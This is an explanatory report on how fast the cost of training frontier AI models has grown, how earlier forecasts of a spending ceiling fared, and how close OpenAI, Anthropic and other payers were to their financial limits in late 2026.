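# How AI labs would behave as frontier training budgets approach economic ceilings

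## What would count as an economic ceiling on AI training?

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts its training data well. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic on specialised chips, and the number of operations is called the model's training compute. Frontier labs are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train models at or near the strongest level of their day. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to measurements that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites. Chips have become cheaper much more slowly, so the cost of training has risen steeply. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the training run cost about $50,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation,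 an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

*Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, cites Epoch AI's finding that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016 and 3.5 times a year since 2020. On that trend, single runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. No economy grows nearly that fast. If the cost of a billion-dollar run kept growing 3.5-fold a year, a run would cost as much as the world's annual output a little over nine years later, so the growth must stop long before then. An economic ceiling is the most that a given payer can spend on frontier training, or the most it is willing to spend, and these two limits differ.

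### Why each generation costs a multiple of the last

Labs accept these bills because the return, though it shrinks, is unusually predictable. Researchers measure a language model's quality by its loss, the size of its errors when it predicts the next fragment of text. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, restate a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022:

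loss = L₀ + a/n^α + b/d^β

Here n is the number of parameters, d is the amount of training data, L₀ is the loss that no amount of scale removes, and a and b are constants. Most estimates of the exponents α and β lie between 0.2 and 0.4. Training takes about 6nd operations and is most efficient when n and d grow together, so ten times the compute lets each grow about 3.2 times. If both exponents are 0.3, the removable part of the loss then falls by about 29%. Each further tenfold increase in compute removes 29% of what is left, so halving the removable loss takes about a hundred times the compute.

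Spending can grow a little more slowly than compute because price-performance, the amount of computing that one dollar buys, improves by about 37% a year on the figures that Hao and Merrill use. Fivefold annual growth in compute therefore needs about 3.6-fold annual growth in spending.

Loss is only a proxy for usefulness, and nobody has a comparably good formula for converting lower loss into revenue. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that larger initial training runs still improve models' capabilities, but that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply afterwards. Those techniques also require computing power.

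### Four bills that look like one

"The cost of training" may refer to the final training run, which produces the model that a lab releases, or to all R&D compute, which includes experiments as well as training. People sometimes also count inference (running a finished model for customers or inside the lab) or building data centres as training costs. These sums can differ tenfold or more.

Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference that year. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The rest paid for scaling experiments, basic research, synthetic data (training material generated by models) and other R&D work.

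Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of the final runs from outside the company. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Mid-range values of 70,000 chips, 120 days and $2 give about $400 million. The company-wide totals come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to guess what OpenAI meant when it spread its research compute over "multiple years" in its accounts, and assumed two. The estimates are good enough to show that OpenAI spent more on experiments than on final runs, but too rough to give the split to more than one significant figure.

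Later evidence also suggests that final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending. Two smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 22.6% of it at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that at each of two developers, research compute in 2025 cost more than ten times as much as the estimated final runs for that year's releases. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. OpenAI's inference share in 2024 was similar, at about a quarter.

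The cost of a training run is also different from the cost of building the data centre. OpenAI rented its computing in 2024, and rent spreads the price of a chip over years of use, while whoever builds the data centre pays at the start. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* puts the cost of building a cluster at about ten times that of the training run it serves. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that the largest feasible run of 2030 would need hundreds of billions of dollars referred to the cost of the cluster. The run would use that cluster for some months, and other work would use it for the rest of its life.

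Confusing these bills leads to wrong conclusions about ceilings. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a smaller final run than GPT-4.5, apparently because market pressure left little time for a bigger one. Meanwhile, its R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Someone looking only at final runs would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was running out of money. Capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, can overstate or understate the computing power a lab has. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but roughly half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Alphabet's capital expenditure therefore greatly overstates what Google DeepMind has to train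 with. Anthropic's capital expenditure was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, about an eighteenth of its compute bill, because other companies had built most of the infrastructure it used.

### Four payers

A lab's own revenue sets the lowest ceiling. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a simplified example on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. A lab spends $100 billion a year on computing. Half goes to inference, which brings in $150 billion of revenue, and half goes to training, leaving a profit of $50 billion. In this example, the lab could double its training budget before it needed outside money, ignoring salaries and other costs. Amodei added that labs must order computing a year or two ahead, so the eventual split between inference and research depends on demand. If demand is higher than expected, less computing is left for research. If it is lower, research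 has plenty of computing but the lab loses money.

A parent company can pay more. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Meta has its own frontier lab, and xAI is now part of SpaceX. Alphabet and Meta are hyperscalers, companies that own very large cloud data centres, and they can fund a lab from operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before it pays for long-lived assets. Free cash flow is what remains after capital expenditure. Once it reaches zero, the parent must borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to spend more. The lab also competes for resources with the parent's cloud customers and the systems that choose advertisements.

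The next limit is how much outside capital a lab can raise from shareholders and lenders. For an independent lab, this can far exceed the cash its business generates. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operations produced $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, while a single funding round in late May raised $65 billion. Investors provide capital based on expected revenue, so this ceiling can fall within weeks when expectations change. Labs raise it further with compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for future computing whether or not they use it. These contracts secure chips before the revenue exists, but the lab cannot cut the cost later.

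A national budget is the highest of the four ceilings. A state can tax and borrow against a whole economy. It may also want a strong model for security reasons, even if the model never earns a return, so the limit on its spending is political.

This order is typical, but a rich parent company may offer a lab more than investors ever would. The ceilings can also move as models improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the extra budget that a given gain in capability brings, through revenue or fundraising, as a quantity to measure. A lab will eventually reach its ceiling if a better model raises the budget by less than the next model costs, but if it raises the budget by more, the ceiling will keep rising ahead of the lab. The size of the economy sets a limit above all four ceilings. Amodei expects AI to speed up economic growth to perhaps 10–20% a year, but compute has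 been growing threefold a year, and he concluded that "at some point you run out of money in the economy".

Shortages of electricity, chips or data are physical limits rather than economic ones. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis covered what was physically feasible and left willingness to pay largely open. Shortages still affect the economic limit because they raise prices. For example, the hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

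### Unable to pay, or unwilling

Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, could each develop a successor to their current model for $10 billion. Alder expects the successor to earn $15 billion but can raise only $6 billion from its revenue and investors. Birch has $30 billion in the bank but expects the successor to earn only $7 billion more than the model it already sells. Neither goes ahead, and from outside the two labs look the same because training compute has stopped growing at both.

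Alder and Birch would respond differently to almost any change in their circumstances. If investors gave each lab another $5 billion, Alder would start training at once, while Birch would leave the money in the bank. If a rival released a better model that would take $5 billion of Birch's existing profits unless Birch kept up, the successor would become worth $12 billion to Birch, which could start training it immediately. Alder would still be $4 billion short, and its investors might have become more nervous.

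A lab in Alder's position has reason to look for money wherever it can, by selling more, charging more, cutting unprofitable work or seeking government backing. Birch has reason to spend on other things, such as engineers or cheaper ways to serve its customers. It also has an overhang, meaning that it could quickly start training at a larger scale than it does now, and it will hold back only as long as its rivals do. These conclusions are deduced from invented numbers, but they give a reason to expect labs to behave differently under the two limits.

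Hao and Merrill formally model the "not worth paying" limit. Their firm chooses the size of its AI model, the amount of training data and the quantity of output to sell. It can charge more for better models, but training and inference both cost money, so it stops scaling up when further spending would lower its profit. The limit depends on how fast customers' willingness to pay rises with quality. If it rises with the logarithm of quality, the most profitable training budget can grow by at most about 4.1 times a year at the current rate of improvement in chips and algorithms. If it rises in direct proportion to quality, the bound is 7.6 times a year.

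Hao and Merrill compare the observed growth of training compute, fivefold a year, with the lower of their two bounds and conclude that labs are scaling faster than is profitable under that bound's assumption. But the fivefold figure counts operations, while the bound is in dollars. As price-performance improves, fivefold compute costs about 3.6 times more each year, which is close to the measured 3.5 and below the bound of 4.1. With this correction, the model gives no sign that labs have scaled past the point of profitability, though an upper bound cannot show that the spending is profitable. Hao and Merrill's conclusion would hold if chips stopped getting cheaper, because fivefold compute would then cost five times as much, and the two bounds would fall to 3 and about 4.7 times a year. The model also assumes a monopoly, so it does not account for the rival who changed Birch's mind.

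Even a lab with unlimited funds can reach a point where more training is not worthwhile. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months are not economic, because better algorithms and techniques keep arriving and a lab in the middle of an old run cannot easily use them.

Real decisions often mix the two limits. Amodei said on the same podcast that Anthropic would not order a trillion dollars of computing a year for 2027, although its revenue had been growing tenfold annually, because nothing could save the company from bankruptcy if revenue reached only $800 billion. A forecast that was wrong by one year would be enough to cause this. Anthropic is thus choosing to buy less because it fears being unable to pay later. Amodei also thought the extra scale was less valuable than it looks. Raising training's share of compute from 50% to 70% enlarges the training budget only 1.4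 times, and with logarithmic returns the same money may do more good in inference or in hiring engineers. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that the extra computing is very valuable if a competitor is buying it. Amodei granted that there was some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

That exchange raises three questions about how labs would behave. Do they race harder as a ceiling nears, or ease off? Do they keep up their safety work (the staff, computing and time that go into testing models for danger, aligning them and securing them) or cut it to pay for training? Do they release models sooner, because they need the revenue, or later?

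## When did forecasters expect the compute trend to stall, and were they right?

These questions become pressing only as a ceiling approaches, and forecasters have been trying since 2018 to predict when that will happen. Most early forecasts had the compute trend ending between 2022 and 2025. It ended sooner, when spending was still far below any ceiling the forecasters had named. A slower trend replaced it and was still running in late 2026. Most forecasts about the slower trend can't be checked until around 2030 or later.

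### The sum behind the forecasts

Nearly all of these forecasts use some version of the same sum:

years left = log(ceiling ÷ current cost) ÷ log(yearly growth in cost)

The yearly growth in cost is the growth in compute divided by the growth in price-performance. If compute grows fivefold a year and price-performance grows 1.49-fold, cost grows 5 ÷ 1.49, or about 3.4-fold. The logarithms give the number of times the current cost must be multiplied to reach the ceiling. For example, a ceiling of a hundred times today's cost is two tenfold increases away, so a cost that grows tenfold every two years reaches it in four years.

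The forecast date of a stall depends heavily on the growth rate and little on the spending ceiling. At 3.5-fold annual growth, doubling the ceiling delays the stall by less than seven months. A forecaster can therefore misjudge the richest funder's budget by a factor of two and still be roughly right about the date.

### Carey's calculation

In May 2018 OpenAI published an analysis, with Dario Amodei as first author, showing that the computing power used in the largest AI experiments had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had used 300,000 times as much as the largest experiment in 2012. Two months later, Carey (2018) asked in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long anyone could afford this growth.

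Carey roughly estimated the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $10 million, including preliminary experiments. DeepMind's chief executive had mentioned hardware worth up to $35 million, but other projects also used it. Cloud prices, adjusted for Google's lower internal costs, implied about $3 million for the final run alone. The price of computing had been falling tenfold every 4 years on the long-run trend and every 12 years on the recent one. Combining these rates with the growth in compute, Carey estimated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

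Carey set the ceiling for a company at $20 billion, close to the yearly research budgets of Amazon and Google at the time. That is 2,000 times his starting figure of $10 million, or 3.3 tenfold increases, which would take 3.7 to 4.6 years. For the US government he used $200 billion, about 1% of GDP and the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Reaching that would require 4.3 tenfold increases and take 4.9 to 6 years. Companies would drop out between spring 2022 and early 2023, and the government by mid-2024. New specialised hardware that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add three to four years, so Carey estimated that the trend could last 3.5 to 10 years in all. He called these figures upper bounds.

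His footnotes contain a small error. Compute was growing tenfold every 0.97 years, or 1.03 tenfold steps a year, but he subtracted the annual fall in prices from 0.97 instead of 1.03. With the correction, cost grows tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years, and spending reaches the company ceiling after 3.5 to 4.2 years and the state ceiling after 4.5 to 5.5.

Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had just told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years on proven hardware. Carey thought this was a bold prediction because he expected companies to run out of money by then. By his figures, the largest experiment of mid-2023 would have cost between $39 billion and $270 billion.

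GPT-4, the leading model of mid-2023, cost about $40 million to train. Epoch AI puts its training compute at around 2×10²⁵ operations, less than a thousandth of what Brockman's forecast implied. Carey was right that the trend could not last, but his ceilings did not end it, because no company had spent even 1% of $20 billion on a single run.

### The break that came early

Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a post he revised in February 2019, read OpenAI's data more pessimistically. He argued that if compute had been growing faster than people realised, each unit of it had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth would be harder to sustain. He relied on Carey for the claim that the trend would meet physical and financial limits within the decade, and gave no costs or ceilings of his own. He expected progress to slow "pretty soon".

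Compute growth had already slowed. AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days by Carey's figure, where one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, give 3,640 for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 was still the largest known run in early 2021, so the record had less than doubled in three years, after doubling about ten times in the three years before. Had the earlier trend continued, the largest run in early 2021 would have needed a hundred times GPT-3's compute and cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

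Google or Amazon could have paid that, since even the upper figure is less than a tenth of Carey's company ceiling. This suggests that the richest companies did not yet think a run of that size was worth the money. They also faced engineering problems. Lohn and Musser report that the largest models no longer fitted on one processor. Nvidia and its partners had to spread each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model from October 2021, over 280 chips, and at that scale the traffic between chips can delay the whole run. OpenAI seemed to Lohn and Musser to have turned from training a bigger model to adapting GPT-3 for products it could sell, such as Codex, which writes code.

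Garfinkel was thus right about compute. He also expected that when the slowdown arrived, people would be underwhelmed by how far AI had come. That prediction is harder to judge. GPT-3 appeared in the middle of the pause and could write news articles that readers mistook for human work.

### A run that costs more than US GDP

Lohn and Musser, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extended the earlier trend, in which training compute doubled every 3.4 months. If the price of computing stayed constant, the largest model of late 2021 should have cost about $450 million to train. A training run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson, $13.25 billion, by May 2023, and more than US GDP by June 2026. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every four years, the cost would exceed GDP by November 2026 instead. If it doubled every two years,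 that would happen by May 2027.

They also checked the chip supply, estimating that about 35 million AI processors were reaching data centres each year. A model on the trend line at the end of 2025 would have needed all of them, running continuously for three years. Even if the supply were ten times their estimate, the trend would reach that limit by December 2026. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, if it had not already.

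That was correct, and it was also a safe forecast in January 2022. Lohn and Musser priced a planned trillion-parameter Nvidia model at $19 million, less than a twentieth of what the line required for that year. At their growth rate, starting the line at $19 million would have postponed its crossing with GDP by only about 15 months. The growth rate was a bigger error than the starting point. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for the Grok 4 model xAI released in July 2025, took about 5×10²⁶ operations. On the old line, a model of that date would have taken about 900 times as much.

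Lohn and Musser did much better when they worked from a model's design. They guessed that GPT-4 would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, and Epoch AI's figure for the actual model comes to about 230,000. They were partly lucky, because they assumed a model with 17.5 trillion parameters, while Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, cites reports of 1 to 1.8 trillion.

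They also inferred that AI progress would have to rely more on better algorithms and narrower applications than on scale, but that does not follow from the end of one growth rate. Compute had been growing more than elevenfold a year on their trend line. After the pause it grew about fivefold a year, still fast enough to raise the cost of a leading run from a few million dollars to hundreds of millions within six years.

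### Forecasts from the slower trend

In 2022 Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and other researchers remeasured the trend and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Sevilla, who directs Epoch AI, told Meyer in 2024 that compute was still growing fourfold a year and efficiency 1.3-fold, so training costs were roughly tripling each year.

If compute grows fourfold a year instead of elevenfold, every projected stall comes years later. A 2022 rerun of Carey's calculation with the six-month doubling time gave another 8 years of fast growth if computing became cheaper only slowly, 12 if hardware progressed moderately, and 18 if prices fell quickly and specialised chips helped a great deal. The forecasters gave these scenarios weights of 75%, 20% and 5%, for an average of a little over nine years, or about 2031. These estimates assume a $200 billion spending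 ceiling, so they describe when a state would run out of money, and companies would run out earlier.

That forecast is not yet due, but its projection for 2025 can already be checked. The central estimate for that year's largest model was about 8×10²⁵ operations, with a 95% range that ended at 1.4×10²⁶. Grok 4 used more than three times the top of that range, so the projection was too low, although forecasters had overestimated compute for years before it.

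Heim warned in 2023 that the hardware cost of a single frontier model could pass US GDP around the mid-2030s. Meyer reports the date without the inputs, but the common formula gives the same result. If the cost starts at $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023 and triples every year, it passes a GDP of about $26 trillion in 2035. Lohn and Musser had predicted it would happen nine years sooner. Heim did not expect anyone to spend that much. He told Meyer that to spend even 1% of GDP on one run, "the capabilities need to be quite good".

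#### What training runs have cost

All these forecasts depend on how fast training costs grow, and *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the most careful measurement. It covers 41 models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. For each model, it estimates what the chips, servers and networking cost, counts the value they lost during the training run, and adds the cost of electricity. Hardware loses value as better chips come out, and on the paper's assumptions it keeps about 72% of its price after a year.

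This method produced Epoch AI's estimate that costs have grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. When Cottier and colleagues used cloud rental prices instead, the cost estimates roughly doubled, but the growth rate hardly changed, at 2.5-fold a year. Leaving out models trained on Google's own chips, whose prices are guesswork, raised the growth rate to about threefold.

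Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4, the most expensive model they covered, cost $40 million to train. Buying its hardware outright would have cost about $800 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has put the training cost at "more than" $100 million, but he may have been counting something broader. Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4 and two other models. Research staff, including their shares in the company, made up 29–49% of the total, and electricity only 2–6%.

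Their extrapolation to a $1 billion run by the start of 2027 has held up well so far. Their trend, starting from GPT-4, implies a cost of about $440 million at the end of 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing for a frontier run at about $500 million. The first $1 billion run may come a little later than they projected, since *Sovereign by necessity*, from August 2026, puts that year's training programmes in the hundreds of millions of dollars and forecasts $1–3 billion per model in late 2027. These comparisons are loose because companies do not publish their training costs and the estimates may not include the same expenses.

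In August 2023 Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, forecast much faster growth, with models costing over $1 billion in 2024 and perhaps $10 billion by 2025. If he meant the cost of the training run and not the cluster, the $10 billion figure was about twenty times too high. Brockman's forecast had erred in the same direction. Both men ran companies that were raising money to train larger models and knew of plans that outsiders could not see, but this did not make their forecasts more accurate.

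#### Extrapolating to 2030 and 2035

In early 2024, Epoch AI's median projection was that the most expensive model would cost $140 billion by 2030. Sevilla called this "a naive extrapolation" and did not offer it as his considered forecast. Tripling GPT-4's $40 million cost every year gives about the same sum in mid-2030 and nearly $900 million at the end of 2025. The 2025 figure is well above the estimate of $500 million, so actual costs have grown more slowly than that.

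Later that year, Epoch AI's study of physical limits found that training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, when a run of 2×10²⁹ operations would be feasible, and that electricity would be the first constraint. The study left open whether anyone would pay for training at that scale. If compute had followed that trend, the largest run of mid-2025 would have used about 2×10²⁶ operations, and Grok 4 used more than twice that. The study therefore looks right so far about what is feasible, but one model is weak evidence about 2030.

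Martens (2024), in the Bruegel working paper *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, used Cottier and colleagues' growth rate to project that a single model would cost $60 billion in 2030 and nearly $6 trillion in 2035. Their own figure for GPT-4, grown at 2.4-fold a year, gives only $15 billion to $37 billion in 2030, so he must have started from a higher cost. He then assumed that five firms would each own their infrastructure, which put investment at $2.5 trillion in 2030 and an impossible $250 trillion, or 160% of world GDP, in 2035. The paper describes the 2030 amount as 7% of world GDP, but it is 7% of the world's total investment and less than 2% of the GDP he projects.

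Martens placed a "credible choke-point" at $1 trillion. If digital firms invested that much in AI and productivity in the remaining nine-tenths of the economy rose by 3%, total output would rise by 2.7%. If the firms captured half of that gain, they would need an economy of over $70 trillion, about the size of all the advanced economies together, to recover their investment. This calculation counts only one year's gain. A lasting rise in productivity would produce gains every year, so firms could recover a one-off trillion more easily than Martens suggests, but they would struggle if they had to invest another trillion every year.

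He expected AI costs to matter for the whole economy within five years and to become unaffordable within ten, by 2034. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that growing budgets cannot sustain the pace of compute growth beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Otherwise, repeating this decade's increase in training compute would take until about 2050.

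### Three errors of different sizes

Carey's forecast for companies shows how much each kind of error matters. The table starts from his figures, with the slip corrected, and uses the slower of his two price trends. It then replaces one input at a time with a later value: fivefold growth in compute, 1.49-fold growth in price-performance, and a company ceiling of $100 billion.

| Input changed | Yearly growth in cost | Years from July 2018 | Date of the ceiling |
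|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9-fold | 3.5 | start of 2022 |
| Compute | 4.1-fold | 5.4 | late 2023 |
| Price-performance | 7.2-fold | 3.8 | spring 2022 |
| Ceiling | 8.9-fold | 4.2 | autumn 2022 |
| All of them | 3.4-fold | 7.6 | early 2026 |

Slower growth in compute shifts the projected date the most. Even with all the changes, the result is wrong, because nobody was spending $100 billion on a training run in early 2026. The fivefold rate covers only the period since 2020 and leaves out the pause before it. From AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 to Grok 4 in July 2025, the record for training compute rose about 3,100-fold, or an average of 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, spending would reach the $100 billion ceiling in 2033. A forecaster in 2018 would have needed to foresee both the pause and the slower growth after it.

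Price-performance has been hard to measure as well as to predict. Carey allowed for gains of between 21% and 78% a year. Lohn and Musser found that the price of a standard calculation had not fallen since 2017, although newer chips trained models two to three times faster by using less precise numbers. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a gain of 49% a year since 2023. The compute that a dollar bought was almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so a forecaster could have found almost no progress or a great deal, depending on which two years they measured. Price-performance gains matter more now that compute grows more slowly. Compared with constant prices, a 49% yearly gain makes the time to reach a ceiling a fifth longer if compute grows elevenfold a year, and a third longer if it grows fivefold.

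The ceiling has also risen. Carey meant his $20 billion to be the most that one of the richest companies could spend on a single experiment. Anthropic, which did not exist when he wrote, was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Because this also pays for serving customers and for many experiments, it does not show that Anthropic would put $20 billion into training one model, but a research budget from 2017 was still a poor guide to what an AI company could raise nine years later.

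### Carey's sum with inputs from 2026

The same calculation can start from $500 million, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* figure for the cost of a current training run. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year according to the latest figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and 2.4-fold a year according to the longer record compiled by Cottier and colleagues. The table counts from the start of 2026 and uses about $300 billion for 1% of US GDP.

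| Yearly growth in cost | $10 billion | $100 billion | 1% of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold | 3.4 years (mid-2029) | 6.1 years (early 2032) | 7.3 years (spring 2033) |
| 3.5-fold | 2.4 years (mid-2028) | 4.2 years (spring 2030) | 5.1 years (early 2031) |

The choice of growth rate moves the $100 billion date by nearly two years, while tripling the ceiling to 1% of GDP moves it by about one. The 3.5-fold rate is more recent, but the 2.4-fold rate fits better with the rise from $40 million for GPT-4 to about $500 million at the end of 2025, or 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) gave about 3.2-fold a year for 124 systems from 2009 to 2022, with large uncertainty about each system. The 2030s are therefore a reasonable guess for a $100 billion run, with the first half of 2030 as the early end of the range.

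A lab may reach its ceiling well before then. Carey compared the cost of one experiment with a company's entire research budget, but OpenAI put only about a tenth of its 2024 R&D compute spending into the final training runs of released models. At the same ratio, a lab that could spend $100 billion a year on R&D compute would have $10 billion for final runs. If it spent all of that on one model, it would reach its limit in 2028 or 2029, as the $10 billion column shows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that the next generation of models will cost between $1 billion and $10 billion each, so the more expensive ones could already be at that limit.

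Somebody must also buy the hardware before the run begins. GPT-4's hardware cost twenty times as much as the run. At that ratio, a $100 billion run would need a $2 trillion cluster, though longer runs would lower the ratio by using more of the hardware's life. Chip supply is also a constraint. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, while the compute of the largest runs has been growing 5-fold. If both rates continue, the largest run's share of new chips will double each year, which cannot go on for long.

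On the other hand, the calculation assumes a fixed ceiling. If the ceiling also grows, the growth in cost has to be divided by the growth in the ceiling. With costs growing 3.5-fold a year, a lab would take 6.3 years to reach a $100 billion ceiling that rises by 50% a year, compared with 4.2 years for a fixed one. With costs growing 2.4-fold a year, it would take 11 years to reach the rising ceiling. If the ceiling rises faster than the cost, a lab never reaches it. Anthropic has recently been in that position, with its compute spending growing fourfold a year while the cost of a frontier run grew at most 3.5-fold. But two more years of fourfold growth would raise its compute spending from $40 billion to $640 billion a year, about twice the 1% of US GDP that Carey thought a government might spend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that companies may sharply cut their spending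 on scaling if the investments fail to bring in revenue, which would lower the ceiling.

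## How close is AI spending to its ceilings in late 2026?

No one paying for AI had reached a hard limit by December 2026, but several companies were spending more than they earned. Analysts expected the five largest cloud companies to spend more on capital projects in their 2026 to 2028 financial years than their operations would bring in. OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for every dollar of sales, and investors were hesitating over its latest request for $20 billion. Anthropic was covering its costs, but it had signed contracts it could honour only by growing quickly.

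### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But at the end of November its annualised revenue (a recent period's sales scaled up to twelve months) was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and 20% below plan, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026).

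OpenAI's loss grew in dollar terms even in its strong third quarter. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports the Wall Street Journal's judgement that the company "remains far off from profitability". The adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, according to *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The adjusted figure leaves out some costs, and Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts the operating loss at $13.5 billion, or $1.35 for each dollar of revenue. Leaked accounts described by capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* put OpenAI's 2025 operating loss at $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, or $1.60 per dollar.

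OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and has $130 billion on its balance sheet, Forlini reports. At that rate the money would last a little under three years. Earlier in 2026 the company expected to use up only $25 billion that year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in*. Its compute commitments were then about $600 billion, or twelve years of revenue at the November level. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, had raised concerns inside the company about paying for these contracts if revenue grew too slowly, though she and Altman dismissed reports that they disagreed. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's committed compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, three times the 2025 amount.

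Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it filed to list on the stock market. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and it made an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, as Tully reports. The accounts also show a loss of about $80 billion, but nearly all of it is a paper loss from revaluing notes that convert into shares, which Anthropic had to do because its shares had risen in value. In the third quarter, revenue rose another 45% to $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales.

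In the second quarter, Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute, up from about 70 cents at the end of 2025. It probably earned less per dollar in the third quarter. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* gives Epoch AI's estimate of nearly $10 billion in compute spending for that quarter, which works out to about $1.70 per dollar if the estimate counts the same costs as the filing.

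#### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Readers of Anthropic's S-1 filing disagree about the size of its compute commitments. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a total of at least $542 billion. Tully counts $630 billion and says Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of it, or $441 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives at least $475 billion for cloud computing and up to $750 billion with chip leases included. Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. The higher totals apparently include unfinished deals, since *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit* (Parekh, 2026) lists up to $150 billion still in negotiation. On Tully's count, the commitments equal about nine years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so by this measure Anthropic is almost as exposed as OpenAI.

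Some of Anthropic's payments are due soon. Its contracts with SpaceX cover up to $120.5 billion of computing from May 2026 through 2029, or about $33 billion a year. Anthropic has also begun leasing equipment for data centres that other companies will run for it, at $125.2 billion over five years, or $25 billion a year. These two commitments alone could cost $58 billion a year, compared with the roughly $40 billion a year Anthropic was spending on all its computing in the third quarter.

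In June 2026, Anthropic's customers had contractually committed to $10.8 billion in revenue, about a fortieth of the spending Anthropic cannot cancel. Kahn reports that about 80% of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use and can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

Still, Anthropic has time to adjust. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its shares began trading in November, and its operations were producing cash. OpenAI has about as much but is running it down by tens of billions a year.

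### Parent companies have outspent their cash flow

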